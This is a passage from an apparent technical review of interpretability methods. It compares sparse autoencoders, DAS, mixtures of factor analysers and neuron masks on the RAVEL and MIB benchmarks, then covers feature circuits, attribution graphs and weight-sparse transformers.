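Making the same edit with an SAE takes an extra step, because none of its latents is labeled "country". Huang and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on activations from Wikipedia sentences. They then trained a classifier to predict each attribute from the latents and chose the latents with the largest weights. To make the edit, they replaced those latents' activations with the ones from the source prompt and decoded the result.

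This selection can go wrong in two ways. First, the latents that best predict a city's country may not be the ones that later layers use. Second, feature splitting may give the dictionary a separate latent for each of the 158 countries in the city data. Changing Paris's country to Japan then requires both the "France" latent and the "Japan" latent. If the selection misses the "Japan" latent, the edit removes France without adding Japan.

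The table gives the 2024 results for Llama2-7B, in per cent, on entities held out from training. The last column gives the average over all attributes of five types of entity, from cities to verbs. The mask method selects individual neurons to swap.

| Method | Country: Cause | Country: Isolation | Language: Cause | Language: Isolation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 70.0 | 40.4 | 5.0 | 91.8 | 48.6 |
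| Mask over neurons | 70.6 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 42.9 | 52.2 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 74.0 | 36.3 | 56.5 |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 51.7 | 86.4 | 60.1 |

Swapping the SAE latents for language gave the source city's language in only 5% of cases, and the Isolation score was high because the swap had so little effect. Overall, the SAE did about as well as an edit that changes nothing. Ordinary DAS changed the country most reliably but usually changed other attributes too. Adding Isolation to the training objective improved it greatly but lowered the Cause score somewhat. These results come from one older model and a small SAE, so they are weak evidence about today's best dictionaries.

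Reconstruction error makes SAE edits even less precise. In the two-neuron example, suppose an SAE reproduces only 80% of each value. It encodes Paris's country and language as 1.6 and 0.8, and Tokyo's country as −0.8. Swapping the country and decoding gives −0.8 and 0.8, so the language value falls from 1 to 0.8 although nobody edited it. A researcher can add back what the SAE missed for Paris, which was 0.4 and 0.2. This restores the language value to 1, but the country value becomes −0.4 instead of −1 because the added 0.4 comes from Paris's country value. DAS avoids both problems because a rotation can be undone exactly.

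### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), using newer models and larger, publicly available SAEs. They also improved the selection of latents by replacing the classifier with a mask over the latents to swap, trained directly on how well the edits worked. They applied the same procedure to plain dimensions (the neurons) and to principal components.

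The benchmark includes RAVEL's cities and adds other variables, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question and the carry in two-digit addition. If the correct option is second in the base question and fourth in the source question, copying the position from the source to the base should make the model choose the base question's fourth option. In addition problems, 17 + 25 has a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so copying the carry value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

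The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3.1 8B gave the expected output at each method's best layer. For the city attributes, half of the edits should leave the answer unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 50%.

| Method | Country | Language | Continent | Option position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 64 | 70 | 83 | 91 | 65 |
| Plain dimensions | 59 | 64 | 80 | 73 | 58 |
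| Principal components | 54 | 57 | 74 | 74 | 56 |
| SAE latents | 57 | 57 | 72 | 65 | 55 |
| Whole activation vector | 53 | 57 | 62 | 68 | 45 |

DAS scored highest on all five variables, and SAE latents scored lower than plain dimensions on each. On the smaller Gemma-2 2B, SAE latents were 1 point ahead of plain dimensions for continent, language and carry, but 9 points behind for country and 19 behind for option position.

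A low score can also mean that the model has no such variable. Every method scored poorly on the carry, and the results for Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not use a carry, or may represent it in a way that no set of directions can isolate.

### Newer methods on the same test

One team entered the variables part of a public competition on this benchmark with two versions of DAS that add a nonlinear step during training. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains on Llama. At the best layer, the simpler version raised the score for country from 64 to 79, for language from 70 to 79 and for continent from 83 to 89, but the score for the carry stayed at 65.

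Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method could find variables that the model lacks. If the model stores only which city a prompt mentions and looks up each attribute later, a powerful enough method could learn which country each city is in and build a country variable from the city's identity. Edits to that variable would succeed even though the method had created it. Linear methods are less able to do this, which is one reason to accept lower scores from them.

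Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, improved the unsupervised side of the comparison by giving up on directions that mean the same thing everywhere. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), divides the activation space into as many as 32,000 regions. Each region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and ten directions of its own, the columns of $W_k$. An activation vector that falls clearly within one region is approximately

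$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z,$$

where $z$ contains its position within the region. One region in Llama covers genres of film and fiction. Moving activations towards its centre makes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "novel" more likely, while one of its local directions favours words about television. The same column of another region's matrix could stand for something unrelated. A region therefore works somewhat like a dictionary latent that is active on its own, with a short fixed vector attached that has meaning only while that latent is active.

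On Llama, MFA scored 62.8 for country, 67.3 for language, 81.6 for continent and 70.5 for option position, which is 5 to 11 points above the paper's scores for SAE latents. MFA also beat plain dimensions on the three city attributes, though not on option position, where DAS was 21 points ahead. The paper reports that MFA beat DAS on continent, 81.6 to 81.1, but Mueller and colleagues' table gives 83 for DAS. On Gemma, MFA's 85.7 is slightly higher than either paper's figure for DAS.

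Some of MFA's gain over SAEs may come from its training data. Shafran and colleagues trained MFA on MIB's training examples and tested it on the validation set, but they reused MIB's published scores for the other methods, and those scores came from pretrained SAEs in the SAE case. An SAE trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline.

In a further test on Gemma, using only the centres from the code hardly changed the city scores, so the region containing a city's activation is enough to indicate the city's continent, country or language. The score for option position fell from 80 to 39, so that variable depends heavily on where an activation lies within its region.

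MFA's centres were also better than SAE latents at steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a concept. Their median steering score was roughly twice as high on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one Llama layer. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reduces the labelling that methods like DAS require. Such labels usually come from a program that computes the correct answer after each swap. The paper's method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and it reads everything else from the model. Suppose the base question has the options X, C, P and A, and the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.05 each. Rescaled to add up to 1, these probabilities become 0.82 for the second position and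 0.06 for each of the others. If the source question's fourth option is its most likely, training adjusts the subspace until the swap makes the base question's fourth option, A, as likely as the source question's fourth option.

Muratore and Mathis report results on par with supervised alignment on MIB, with the same amount of data and training. After additional training for control, their subspace produced the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases without a source prompt. This makes supervision less work, but a person still has to name the variable and list its possible values before training.

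### Is the contest fair to SAEs?

DAS has an advantage in these tests because it learns its directions from examples of successful edits to a chosen variable, such as "country", whereas an SAE's dictionary is complete before anyone chooses a variable. Its lead over SAEs mostly reflects the value of these labels, so Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods.

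SAE latents generally did no better than neurons, and this result is harder to explain away, because neurons also exist before anyone chooses a variable and were selected with the same kind of mask. If SAE latents were closer to the model's own variables, they should have done better.

SAE latents may have been at a disadvantage for two reasons. The mask has to choose from many more latents than neurons, with only about 100 training examples for the multiple-choice task. A variable with many values may also occupy many latents, some of them rare. But the cities task has 100,000 training examples, and SAE latents had no clear advantage there either. MFA's results suggest that an unsupervised method can do better when the same kind of mask selects its components, although the difference in training data weakens this evidence.

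### Finding concepts nobody has listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such benchmarks test SAEs on the wrong task. In RAVEL and MIB, the concept is an input, such as "country", which the method has to find or change. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the concept is the output, as in the question "Which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it?" A researcher asking this cannot train DAS, because there is no variable to label yet. An SAE's dictionary supplies thousands of candidate properties, and the researcher can check which ones correlate with clicks.

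The evidence they survey fits this division. In one study of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on the original activations, even with scarce data or noisy labels. In another study, four simpler methods detected 500 concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and further training of the model also worked better than the SAE for steering. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

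Peng and colleagues explain the classification results by noting that a reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the activations it comes from. This limits what a classifier could achieve in principle. But a code with less information can still make the relevant part easier to learn, so the tests with scarce data are better evidence against using SAEs for classification than this general argument.

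The successes that Peng and colleagues cite all use SAEs to discover unknown concepts. Researchers have proposed concepts that predict engagement with headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress, and have found which concepts a language model represents after it writes the first line of a poem. Peng and colleagues do not claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they mention several newer papers with better results on such tasks.

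How much a discovery proves depends on whether it is about the data or the language model. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can test the claim without the SAE by labelling new headlines by hand, so it does not matter whether another seed would produce that latent. A claim about the language model still needs an intervention. For this, researchers could combine the two approaches by finding a candidate variable with an SAE and then training DAS on labelled examples of it, which may well allow a cleaner edit.

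### Linking active features into a graph

Changing one feature shows that it affects the model's output, but not how the model computes it from earlier features or how it affects later ones. Researchers describe these connections as a circuit, a graph whose nodes are parts of the network and whose edges show how they influence one another. The nodes were originally large components, such as attention heads. Samuel Marks and colleagues instead used SAE latents as nodes and called the results sparse feature circuits.

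The method starts with the latents that are active on a prompt, in several layers, and estimates each one's effect on the output. Measuring every effect directly would require running the model separately for each latent. Zhao's derivative-based approximation is much quicker, and a common refinement for large changes averages each derivative over several steps between the latent's old and new values. The researchers keep the latents whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold and calculate the edges between them in a similar way. They also include the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes, since part of the computation may pass through what the dictionaries missed.

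Attribution graphs, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues used in a 2025 study of the "biology" of a language model, rely on transcoders. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, but a transcoder uses the activations entering one part of the network to predict those that come out later. Its latents can therefore stand in for a step of the computation. If the researcher also fixes the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents. Each contribution becomes an edge in the graph.

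Suppose a latent for "French" receives input from a latent for "France" and from one that is active when the text asks about a language:

$$\text{French} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{France} + \text{language question} - 2).$$

On the prompt "People in Paris speak", the two earlier latents have made-up activations of 1.5 and 1.2, so "French" has an activation of 0.7. The graph shows edges of 1.5 and 1.2 leading to it, and a reader can follow the chain from "Paris" to "France" to "French" and on to the model's answer.

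### Why the graph describes one prompt

If the prompt asks which continent Paris is in, the language-question latent is inactive. The input to "French" is then 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. "French" is not in the active set, so the new graph has no edge from "France" to "French", although the weight between them is unchanged. Someone who had seen only this graph would not know the connection exists.

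Even on the first prompt, an edge differs from the effect of removing a latent. With "France" at zero, the input to "French" is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so its activation falls from 0.7 to 0, which is less than the edge's value of 1.5. To confirm a chain, researchers therefore have to intervene on its latents and run the original model again.

A graph that holds attention fixed also leaves out how the model chooses which tokens to read from. When a prompt lists where several people live, the model uses attention to find the token that belongs to the right person. The graph shows what information arrived from that token but does not explain why the model read from it.

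A description valid for all inputs would need the weights between all latents, not just the active ones. Two layers with 16,384 latents each have about 268 million possible connections, compared with 1,024 between active latents if 32 are active in each layer. The weights are easy to calculate as the dot product of each earlier latent's direction with each later latent's encoder weights. But directions in superposition overlap, so even unrelated latents usually have a non-zero connection. Finding the connections that matter requires knowing which latents are active together, and how strongly, across all the inputs the model might get. The description would also have to cover the rules that set the attention patterns, keep reconstruction errors small on every kind of input, and use latents that do not depend on the training seed.

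Many researchers settle for a circuit that covers one task. MIB has a separate track for these. One of its tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer to an altered prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ within a network $N$ is

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

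where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. If the preference is 5 in the full network, 1 with everything replaced and 4.2 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.8.

Mueller and colleagues measured the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across circuits of different sizes. On the task with Mary and John, the distance was 0.01 to 0.03 for the best methods and about 0.7 for random circuits. For Llama on the harder of two sets of school science questions, the smallest distance was 0.18. The nodes of these circuits are attention heads and whole feedforward layers, so a faithful circuit shows where a computation takes place but doesn't give its parts readable meanings.

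A circuit for a task can still obscure differences between prompts. Arad and colleagues report that one team in the circuit part of the BlackboxNLP competition found that the same edge could help the correct answer on some examples of a task and hurt it on others. The team removed edges whose effects did not have a consistent sign, and its circuits were among those that best matched the full model's behaviour.

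### Training a model with few connections

Researchers use dictionaries to interpret networks that are already trained, while weight-sparse training aims to produce networks that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forces most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few others. It then searches for the smallest circuit that can perform a given task. The circuit's nodes are the model's own units, so reading them requires no separate dictionary and involves no reconstruction error.

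Averaged over a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models, which have no such restriction. The sparse and dense models had similar pretraining loss, so the sparse circuits were not smaller just because the sparse model was worse at predicting text. Removing only the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance, which shows that the model needed those nodes for the task. More accurate circuits required more edges.

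The main drawback is that someone has to train a new model, and the constraint limits what a model of a given size can do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes these models as keeping "some language modeling capability". The method also does not make an existing dense model readable. The 2025 paper partly addresses this with bridges, which are linear maps between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. With bridges, a computation can switch between the two models from one layer to the next and still predict text well. A readable unit in the sparse model might then help explain the dense one if both models compute their answers in the same way. Similar predictions alone do not establish that they do.

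Small circuits also do not describe a model on all inputs, because one weight can belong to many circuits and play a different part in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* therefore looks for explanations of single weights. A weight has the same value on every prompt, so its explanation has to cover every circuit it belongs to. The paper finds such explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, including one trained on computer code, but not in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. In a sparse model, most of the remaining weights are zero and need no explanation. Someone would still have to work out how the explained weights act together, since the effect of one weight depends on the activations the others produce.
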